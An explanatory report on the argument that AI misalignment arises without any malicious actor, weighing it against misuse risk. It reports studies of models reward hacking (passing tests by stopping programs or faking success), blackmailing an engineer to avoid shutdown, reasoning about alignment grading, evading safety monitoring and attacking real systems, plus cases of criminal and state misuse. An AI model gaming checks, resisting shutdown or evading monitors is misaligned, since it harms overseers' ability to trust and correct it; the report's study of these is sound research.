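# The argument that AI misalignment needs no malicious actor and so accompanies every deployment

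## What does the argument claim?

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually distinguish misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a capable system to do great harm, from misalignment, in which the system causes great harm that nobody wanted because training left it with aims or habits its makers did not intend. Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm and can get hold of the technology. The no-malicious-actor argument claims that misalignment requires no such person, so some danger is present whenever anyone deploys a capable model, however good their intentions.

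Suppose a hacker wants to cut off a region's electricity. The hacker opens an ordinary account with an AI company, gets its model to help find weaknesses in the grid operator's software, and attacks.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan by researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical company that trains an AI system to write software. Programmers review each change the system proposes, and the company rewards the system according to how many of its changes go into the live product. The system learns to get its changes accepted, even when the code is not good. It writes mediocre tests that are easy to pass and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. The developers grow confident and give it more permissions and less oversight. It then slips in a change with a security hole that lets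 it release further code without any review.

The hacker is a malicious actor, meaning a person or group that wants to cause the harm. The term excludes people who are only careless, hurried or mistaken. The hacker's act is misuse, which means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The coding system shows misalignment, which means that an AI system has aims or behavioural tendencies its developers did not intend. Deployment means putting a model to work on real tasks, whether for the public or inside the company that built it, so the coding system was deployed even if no customer ever used it. Catastrophe means harm to a large part of humanity, or a lasting loss of human control.

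### Four risk areas and two senses of misalignment

Misuse and misalignment are two of the four areas into which Shah and colleagues divide the risks.

| Area | What happens | What drives the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure with a system's help |
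| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The system is an adversary | A system gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it "knows" they are wrong |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | The world is complex | An agent running a power grid burns out a line that, unknown to it, needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm arises among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture | AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities bit by bit, and people gradually lose control |

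The areas overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company.

Mistakes have no malicious actor behind them either, yet Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, works fairly well against harm that no person or AI system is trying to cause. So the absence of a malicious human does not make a risk large. Shah and colleagues worry more about misalignment because the system itself may work around the checks. Although the no-malicious-actor argument doesn't require a malicious human, its catastrophic form usually treats the AI system as an adversary.

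DeepMind's definition of misalignment covers only behavior that the system knows its developer did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has the same restriction and classes unintentional failures as accidents. But Shah and colleagues at DeepMind use "know" very broadly, to include whatever one could in principle predict from the system and its training, even if the system could not put it into words. On this reading, a chatbot that flatters users because raters rewarded agreement is misaligned, and so is a lending model that has learned to mark down minority applicants. A joke about death, told to a user who happens to be at a funeral, is only a mistake, because nobody had told the system about the funeral.

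Misalignment here has the same wider sense as in the coding example. It means unintended aims or tendencies, whether or not the system knows they are unintended and whether or not they have caused harm yet. A model can have such a tendency and still work well for months. A single error caused by missing information does not count as misalignment.

From outside it can be hard to tell which of these has occurred. In an example from *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), an agent with the job of fixing a storage overflow deletes the company's production database. The agent may have been making a clumsy attempt at the job, or it may have dropped the job for another aim; the command is the same. (The paper's term for the clumsy attempt is "capability misuse", though no person misuses anything. Misuse here always has a human being behind it.)

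Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, start from a common definition on which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Designers and users want different things when the user is a hacker. This report uses the developer's intent as the standard, so a model that obeys a hacker against its developer's wishes may be both misused and misaligned.

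### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training can give an AI system aims or tendencies that its developers did not intend.
2. Good intentions on the part of developers and users do not prevent this.
3. Every deployment of a capable system therefore carries some risk from misalignment.
4. Catastrophic misuse needs a malicious actor with access to a capable system, and such actors are rare.
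5. Misalignment therefore has more occasions to occur than catastrophic misuse does.

The coding system illustrates premises 1 and 2. Everyone at the company wanted good code, but the reward they chose happened to favour something else.

Premise 3 does not quite follow from the earlier premises. Training can produce unintended aims, but it may not have done so in a given model, and a developer who could establish that a model had none could deploy it without this risk. Reaching premise 3 requires the further assumption that nobody can yet establish this with certainty, so "some risk" partly describes what developers do not know. Shah and colleagues accept this assumption. They call misalignment an open problem and allow for anything from a world in which current training methods largely suffice to one in which nobody can effectively oversee a superhuman system.

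The risk in a given deployment may also be very small. A model that sorts a shop's email may well have odd tendencies, but it has few means of causing a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that catastrophic risk requires no hostility or intention to harm. They add that a failure becomes a catastrophe for civilisation only if it has real-world consequences, spreads on a large scale and defeats attempts to stop it, and that evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the whole sequence. An account of how training goes wrong covers only the beginning of that sequence.

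### From some risk to a larger risk

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The weaker one is that each deployment of a capable system carries some risk of catastrophe, even though nobody involved wants it. The stronger one is that misalignment poses a larger total risk than misuse.

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has come close to the modest conclusion about its own Claude models. In February 2026 it published a risk assessment that dealt largely with what models might do without malicious human input. It considered this risk low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

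The strong conclusion needs more than premise 5, which is only about the number of occasions. It also needs the probability of catastrophe on each occasion and some measure of how bad the catastrophe would be. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that an event has probability *p* on each of *n* occasions, and that the occasions are independent, so that what happens on one has no bearing on the others. The chance that the event fails to happen on a given occasion is 1 − *p*. The chance that it fails to happen on all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

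1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In an invented example, a thousand deployments each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in catastrophe through misalignment, which gives a total chance of about 1%. Ten malicious actors with access, each with a 1 in 100 chance of bringing about a catastrophe, give a total of about 9.6%. Misalignment here has a hundred times as many opportunities to cause a catastrophe but roughly a tenth of the risk. If the chance per deployment is 1 in 1,000 instead, the total for misalignment is about 63% and the ranking reverses. The five premises don't establish which figures are closer to the truth.

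Comparing total risks also requires weighing severity, which could change the ranking again. An attack that kills a large part of humanity and a permanent loss of control over the future may not be equally bad.

There are no good estimates of the probabilities. Shah and colleagues are most concerned about disaster caused by a system that pursues a long-term goal of its own while appearing obedient. In 2025 they judged one necessary step, that training instils such a goal, to be anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. The condition that deployments fail independently is also hard to meet, because a thousand deployments of the same model share any flaws it has.

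Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that AI systems of superhuman ability would pose catastrophic risks whether misaligned or aligned, and that reducing the risk from misalignment can increase the risk from misuse. A would-be dictator can carry out a plan with an AI system only if the system reliably does what the dictator wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse easier, though in principle some approaches could reduce misalignment without doing so. Even an accurate ranking of the two risks today could therefore be out of date once alignment methods improve, without any change in anyone's motives.

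### Where the idea comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is an early technical treatment. It broadly describes an "accident" in machine learning as a case where a designer has an objective in mind, but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Its running example is an office cleaning robot whose designers want a clean office and intend no harm. The robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

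Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme scenarios because they thought talk of superintelligent machines could become needlessly speculative, and that the practical faults of ordinary machine learning were reason enough to work on the problem. But they expected the problem to grow as systems gained direct control over things like industrial processes, where people might be unable to correct a harmful action in time. Their paper supports premises 1 and 2, and gives a reason to think the stakes in premise 3 rise with autonomy.

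The philosopher Bostrom compares malicious and well-meaning actors more clearly in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a work about technology in general. He asks whether some future invention might by default devastate the civilisation that makes it. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

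A Type-1 technology makes mass destruction too easy. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it. The danger comes from what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than a hundred people in a population of 100 million. He also notes that if each actor has some independent chance of taking an action, the chance that at least one takes it approaches certainty as the number of actors grows. This is the formula above with a large *n*, applied to malicious people. Premise 4 relies on such people being rare, but their rarity offers little protection once enough people have access to a sufficiently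 destructive technology.

With a Type-2a technology, powerful actors would gain from a destructive act, as they would if a nuclear first strike were safe for the attacker. With a Type-2b technology, a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming.

Of Bostrom's categories, Type-0 is the closest to the no-malicious-actor argument. A Type-0 technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation inadvertently. Bostrom's historical illustration is the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Twelve years earlier, Manhattan Project physicists had considered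 whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations correctly ruled it out. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the lithium calculation and not in the earlier one. Bostrom writes in a note that Type-0 is the limiting case of Type-1, with the number of ill-intentioned people required reduced to zero. Normally responsible people can cause the devastation by going ahead with the technology after ordinary scrutiny.

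Misaligned AI only partly fits Bostrom's Type-0 category. He reserves Type-0 for bad luck, where the people in charge would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination because they wrongly expected the benefits to outweigh the harms. If a developer releases a system before it is safe for fear that a less careful rival will release one first, Bostrom classifies the case as Type-2a. The developer may mean well in both cases. Another difference is that devastation is the default outcome of a Type-0 technology, whereas premise 3 requires only some risk.

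*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), states the strongest form of the argument in its title. "It" is an artificial superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding, and "anyone" means any company or group, whatever its motives. In terms of the formula, Yudkowsky and Soares put *p* close to 1, so a single system is enough and the number of malicious actors hardly matters. But their claim is only about superintelligence and does not include a figure for the risk of deploying a coding assistant.

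## How can a well-meaning developer build a misaligned system?

Developers influence a model's aims only through the training material they choose and the way they score the results. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of weights until the scores are good. If two sets of weights score equally well, nothing in the scores favors the one the developers intended.

### The three stages of training

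A language model's training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word in a passage of text (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts each weight slightly to make that word more likely. After a vast number of these steps, the model can continue almost any kind of text, from proofs to recipes.

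According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a model to simulate characters, or personas, because continuing a written quarrel well, for example, requires imitating the people in it. Later training refines one of these personas, the helpful assistant. The developer wanted the model to gain a broad knowledge of language and the world, but the pretraining text also includes many stories about computers that turn on their makers, so the model learns to simulate those characters too.

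The developer then fine-tunes the model on example conversations, written by people or other models, in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants. This makes the model more likely to respond in the same way. But the examples can cover only some situations, and the model may behave quite differently in others.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models, like models from other companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chat, whereas the scenario gave the model tools and let it act on its own. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell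 back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Even the people who prepare a model's training examples cannot easily predict what it will learn from them. The obvious repair, training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, did at least as well, although these conversations were far less like the test.

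The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human raters, another AI model or an automatic check, such as software tests. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such methods necessarily compress a rich set of human values into something much simpler, such as a single number or a pass mark.

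### A reward that measures the wrong thing

Let *V* be the value of an attempt to the developers and *R* the score it receives. The difference between them is an error, *E*, so

*R* = *V* + *E*.

Training raises a model's reward. The model can increase its reward by doing better work or by reward hacking, which means finding attempts that the scoring overrates. While a model is weak, better work may be the easier route. Once honest improvement becomes hard, or the model becomes good at spotting faults in the scoring, reward hacking raises the reward more.

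*Countdown-Code* (2026) attributes reward hacking to an imperfect reward combined with enough pressure to raise it. This combination can lead models that otherwise behave well to cheat. The paper also cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Leading models cheated on up to 76% of the realistic versions.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects cases from about a decade. In an early one, a program playing a boat-racing game sped in circles picking up bonuses and never finished the race. In another, a simulated claw learned to hover in front of a ball so that a human observer thought it had grasped the ball.

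In a more recent case, OpenAI wanted to offer ChatGPT with a "Nerdy" personality and trained a reward model to recognise the style. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the chatbot began to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of those answers, and they mentioned the creatures too. Everyone involved wanted a more entertaining chatbot. The same mechanism has had more serious results, including a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, and a July 2026 attack by OpenAI models on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

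Telling a model not to cheat may not stop it. Rogero recounts a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions. It also cheated in 80% when told "Please do not cheat", in 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, and in 70% when told that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease. These differences may be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. The model had enough information about what people wanted, but its training had still made cheating likely.

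Human mistakes can also reward deception. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explained how in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. Suppose a person rates a model's answers and is wrong about 5% of the questions (the figure is invented). A model that always answers truthfully gets good marks on 95% of the questions, while one that gives whatever answer the rater will believe gets good marks on all of them. The rater works in good faith and wants honest answers, but the scores reward deception. A panel of experts could audit some of the answers and would make fewer errors, but the scores would then reward whatever convinces the panel.

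### An aim that fits only the training cases

A model can learn an unintended aim even when its training is scored accurately. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns an aim that matches the intended one on the training cases but differs from it elsewhere. No score can distinguish the two aims during training, because both lead to the same behaviour there.

A simple example is a 2018 study, described by Rogero, in which Zech and colleagues trained models to detect pneumonia in chest scans. Some hospitals had higher rates of pneumonia than others, and the models learned to recognise where a scan came from. This helped with scans from familiar hospitals, but the models did much worse on unfamiliar ones. Rogero counts the case as reward hacking, but it fits better here because a model that detected pneumonia perfectly would have scored at least as well. The problem was the correlation between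 hospital and diagnosis in the training data.

The argument about catastrophe needs systems with aims, and a shortcut for reading scans is hardly an aim. Karnofsky says a system has an aim if it chooses and plans so as to bring about a particular state of the world, as the chess computer Deep Blue chose moves that led towards checkmate. Having an aim in this sense doesn't require feelings or consciousness. He uses human evolution as an example of aims going astray. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people pursue status and pleasure, and they invented birth control. Karnofsky admits the analogy has many problems, since AI developers have tools that natural selection lacked.

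One of those tools is variety in the training material. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to safety exercises that did not need them, and this substantially reduced misbehaviour in scenarios where the model acted on its own. But variety helps most when developers know, or happen to guess, which difference between training and use will matter. They can easily fix a hospital effect, for example, once someone has noticed it.

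### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training or testing because it is being judged, so the problem is harder to catch than either of these faults. The model has an aim that its developers did not intend and that extends beyond the current task. It can also work out that the developers would change it or switch it off if it behaved badly. Behaving well then serves the unintended aim, at least until the model can act freely.

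Karnofsky argues that almost any ambitious aim could produce good behaviour in training if the system is capable enough. A system that aims for power and a system that aims to help people would both do what earns a good review. Penalising each deception that developers catch may teach the system honesty, but it may also make matters worse by teaching the system to deceive only when nobody will notice. If developers retire the systems they catch, the better deceivers stay in use.

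An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 produced something close to this on a small scale. According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad if you teach it to cheat*, researchers taught a model to cheat on coding exercises and later placed it in a simulated job as a customer service agent. One request contained a hidden offer from a hacking group, which promised to free the model from its restrictions if it installed a back door. The model declined, and anyone who saw only the refusal would have judged its behaviour acceptable. But its written reasoning showed that it had recognised it was in a training environment and expected a penalty in its alignment grading. It also considered that by refusing it might miss a chance to lose its safety constraints.

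Researchers had deliberately taught this model to cheat, and it wrote out its reasoning where they could read it. Whether ordinary training would give a model a lasting hidden aim is still conjecture. The question is hard to settle by observation because a model that hid such an aim well would look like a model without one.

### Does cheating spread?

The Anthropic researchers studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to fool coding tests, through either invented documents or hints in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training that were vulnerable to these tricks. As they expected, the model learned to cheat pervasively.

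The model also misbehaved in tests that had little to do with passing coding exercises. CyberScoop reports that it cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues, disrupted monitoring and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers used it as a coding agent, it tried to undermine their work on preventing reward hacking. They had not trained it to deceive anyone. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* quotes Anthropic as saying the deception emerged "solely as an unintended consequence" of the cheating. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault leads to misbehaviour across many tasks.

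Three measures reduced the wider misbehaviour. The first was to close the loopholes so that the model never learned to cheat, and the second was to give it safety training on a diverse set of tasks. Ordinary training from human feedback was less effective, because it removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex work. The third measure, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely failed to appear, possibly because a model that cheats with permission does not learn to see itself as disobedient. Nobody understands the effect well, and Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that common fixes for emergent misalignment can hide it, so that it appears only when the context contains particular triggers.

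Later experiments have given mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main finding in *Shallow Beliefs* using Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They made the tests incorrect in 103 coding problems, so that the model could score well by stopping the program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected answers. Models that learned to cheat scored higher on a combined measure of misalignment that included blackmail and framing a colleague. Models trained with inoculation prompts also cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

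Jose and Stastny then tried to provide the inoculation in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. Yet once it had learned to cheat it became *more* misaligned than models without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A well-meant safety measure had appeared to work and had then made the outcome worse. (They tested only one model, and suggest that a larger or better set of documents might do better.)

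*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models. Reward hacking was easy to produce, but misalignment was inconsistent. In runs where models had learned about the tricks from documents, average misalignment across a set of tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of that came from a single test, in which one model framed a colleague 65% of the time. The two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already put through its own training, did not learn to cheat from the documents. Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in these experiments.

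Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found even less misalignment beyond the cheating itself. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on varied coding tasks with loopholes and let the models discover the tricks themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. To get past one set of tests, it replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. But on six tests of broader misalignment, both models scored close to zero, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. The researchers also told the models during training that cheating was evil, hoping to make them worse, but this did not work. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a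 general disposition to do wrong.

Cheating therefore seems to lead to wider misbehaviour in some cases, but far from all. The choice of model clearly matters. Telling the model about the tricks in advance may also matter, because it could lead the model to treat cheating as part of a bad character.

In another 2026 experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained "Hacker-Opus", a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. The model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. To succeed at a task, it would carry out a long series of harmful actions. But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. A model can evidently be dangerous without the long-term aim that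 deceptive alignment requires.

### From an unintended aim to a catastrophe

Karnofsky argues that systems "built and deployed with good intentions" could still end up aiming to defeat humanity, meaning to take control of the world away from people. He assumes that companies build extremely powerful systems by trial and error, push them to be ever more ambitious, and take no specific measures against the problem. On those assumptions, he considers disaster more likely than not. The evidence for the steps in his argument varies a good deal.

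| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewards some behaviour that only looks good | Strong, from experiments and released models |
| Systems learn aims their developers did not intend | Good for narrow aims, such as passing a test by any means |
| Some of those aims are ambitious and long-term | Conjecture; Hacker-Opus showed no sign of them |
| Gaining power and avoiding shutdown would serve almost any such aim | A theoretical argument, with some support from fictional scenarios such as the blackmail test |
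| Systems hide their aims until they can succeed | Fragments, such as the model that refused the hackers' offer for fear of a penalty |
| Systems become able to overpower humanity | Conjecture about future systems |

Karnofsky found the part about power less convincing than the rest. He deliberately started by assuming no countermeasures, but that assumption no longer describes the leading companies, which now train and test against many of these faults. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, he considered possible remedies, such as limiting what a system knows or may do and using AI systems to check one another.

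The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) addresses why a sensible company would deploy a misaligned system. Carlsmith considers systems that outdo the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, make plans, and understand what power would let them do. His third premise is that a system that never seeks power in unintended ways, on any input it meets in use, will be much harder to build than one that sometimes would but is "at least superficially attractive to deploy". A company can see that a system is useful and behaves well on the inputs it has tried, but it cannot try every input the system will meet, and competitors and customers give it strong reasons to go ahead.

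Experience with much weaker systems gives the premise some support. In 2026, Anthropic reported that several Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises that a configuration error had left open to the internet. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it could not trace the models' biased reasoning to a single root cause. But Carlsmith's premise compares systems that did not exist when he wrote, so he had to judge how much harder the safe kind would be to build. He multiplied his estimates for six premises to get a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He called this estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

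Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that useful systems must pursue goals in the strong sense the argument requires. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk, suggests that a system might plan well enough to do its job and still be a bundle of habits that doesn't push the world towards any single outcome. Karnofsky answers that commercial pressure makes companies want systems that will do whatever it takes to beat a rival, which favours the pursuit of outcomes over fixed habits. This explains why developers might move towards such systems, but not how far they will go.

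Grace also questions whether a slightly wrong aim would be disastrous. Machine learning produces convincing human faces although nobody can write down exactly what a face is, so perhaps it can learn human values closely enough too. Defenders reply that recognising a face is different from searching for the most face-like object possible, which might well end in something no person would call a face. This is the same point as with *E*, that a hard enough search finds the errors in a measure. It applies less to a system that settles for a good result instead of searching for the extreme one.

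Grace also objects that the argument proves too much. Corporations pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and do not share human values perfectly, yet they have not taken over the world. Carlsmith had already noted that corporations depend on human abilities and values in ways that an organisation made up only of AI systems would not. Employees can refuse to carry out a plan. How much protection this gives depends on how much of the work people still do.

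Grace also points out that an AI system's aims might be short-term, which would give it little reason to seize lasting power. Recent evidence mostly supports her. Hacker-Opus pursued reward only within its task, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in the attacks on real systems. Carlsmith's reasoning also implies that such faults are easier to contain, because a system that does not seek power can do only the harm its existing power allows and will not resist when people try to stop it. A reckless system could still do serious damage before anyone noticed, and could do more as developers assign longer tasks and wider permissions.

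## Does catastrophic misuse really depend on rare bad actors?

Premise 4 is that catastrophic misuse requires a malicious actor with access to a capable system, and that such actors are rare. In practice, the actor must also want mass harm, be able to use the system, and get around its safeguards, which include trained refusals, filters that screen requests, and staff who look for abuse. The actor must then act in the physical world, which may take a laboratory, materials, money and helpers.

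The argument treats this combination as rare because each condition rules out most of the people who meet the others. Few people want to kill millions, and most of those who do could not run a laboratory. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, describes a group that came closer than most, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific expertise. Its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted, and one historian writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult had some of the skill it needed to cause a catastrophe, but not enough, and its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that AI will supply the competence such groups lack.

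The cult's history also shows that the conditions are not independent, because people who want to cause mass harm badly enough look for the skills and equipment they lack.

### A thousand people in a billion

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported. If one user in a million wanted mass harm, in line with Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual, OpenAI would have about a thousand such users. The rate is uncertain, but even one ten times lower would leave a hundred. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible, "if not overwhelmingly likely", that some users of an AI system have nefarious purposes. On this view, every mass deployment carries a risk of misuse, just as it carries a risk of misalignment.

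The contrast between the two risks then depends on what each malicious user can achieve. Suppose that a thousand users want a catastrophe and that each has a 1 in a million chance of causing one. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%. If better models raise each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the same thousand users have a total chance of about 9.5%, and at 1 in 100 it is above 99.9%.

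Reducing the number of malicious users helps less as each one becomes more capable. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, point out that halving the number of people who would choose mass destruction would not halve the risk if any one of them could cause it alone. Cutting the number of malicious users from 1,000 to 500 halves the 0.1% risk given earlier, but lowers the risk of more than 99.9% only to 99.3%.

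### What companies have caught

AI companies regularly report on the malicious users they catch. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025 (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The full number was higher, because the study included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, but that figure covers policy violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how many users were malicious.

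Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included suspected state spies, criminals, spyware vendors and propagandists. The table gives some examples. Details of the surveillance case come from The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

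| Kind of misuse | Who did it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion | Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Over a terabyte of data stolen from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Espionage | An operator linked to Russian intelligence | Mail stolen from at least eight organisations |
| Surveillance | A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service | A system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards |
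| Fraud | A China-based app studio | At least 25,000 people in conversation with fake dating profiles over two weeks |
| Weapons software | A cell in northern Yemen | A test of a guided rocket, which apparently failed |

Propaganda campaigns have mostly had less effect. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably run from China, that attracted little real engagement. A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 also seems to have reached small audiences. But in October the company reported a Russian operation in Latin America that it rated Category 5 on its impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. An Iranian operation in the same report placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*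 (2026).

These harms are serious, but none is a catastrophe on the scale that premise 4 concerns, and most of these operators did not want one. An extortion gang, for example, wants money and needs a functioning economy to spend it in. It is malicious, but it intends theft rather than the death of a large part of humanity. None of the companies reports how many users want mass death.

In the five closest cases, people used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic says they were working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It also warns that skilled actors hide their aims behind legitimate research, and that some researchers may not know what their work is for. The Next Web reports that Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence work, said nobody announces a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way".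 The fact that no banned user declared a plan for mass murder is therefore only weak evidence that none had one.

The companies also see little of what happens outside their own services. OpenAI notes that Chinese covert operations emphasise running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the operators' own machines. An operator who never sends a request to OpenAI or Anthropic will not appear in their figures.

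### Is each bad actor becoming more capable?

In October 2025 Nimmo and colleagues saw malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new ways to attack. Anthropic described a larger change eleven months later. A lone political hacker, several criminals and a state spy had each sustained attacks on multiple victims that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. Its AI agents searched for software flaws continuously, even while the operators were away.

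To measure the trend, Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a score from 0 to 100 based on the threat its user posed, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, which suggests that unskilled people can now do a good deal of damage. Most users still wanted help with preparation. About 69% used the model to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network after a break-in.

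The highest score, 100, went to a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The operators chose the targets, and the AI carried out much of the intrusion, selecting what to probe next without instruction. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported in the same month that attackers had begun to use malware that uses AI to change its own behaviour while running.

Computer attacks are the easiest for an AI model to help with, because nearly all the work happens on a computer. A biological attack also takes practical laboratory skill, equipment and materials. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which people with internet access and a language model produced attack plans that were not significantly more viable than those of people with internet access alone. Such results go out of date quickly. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak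 to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about current models. Having access to a model still isn't enough to make a biological weapon, because the plan has to work in a laboratory, but the knowledge needed to make the plan is a weaker barrier than it was.

### Restricted, public and open release

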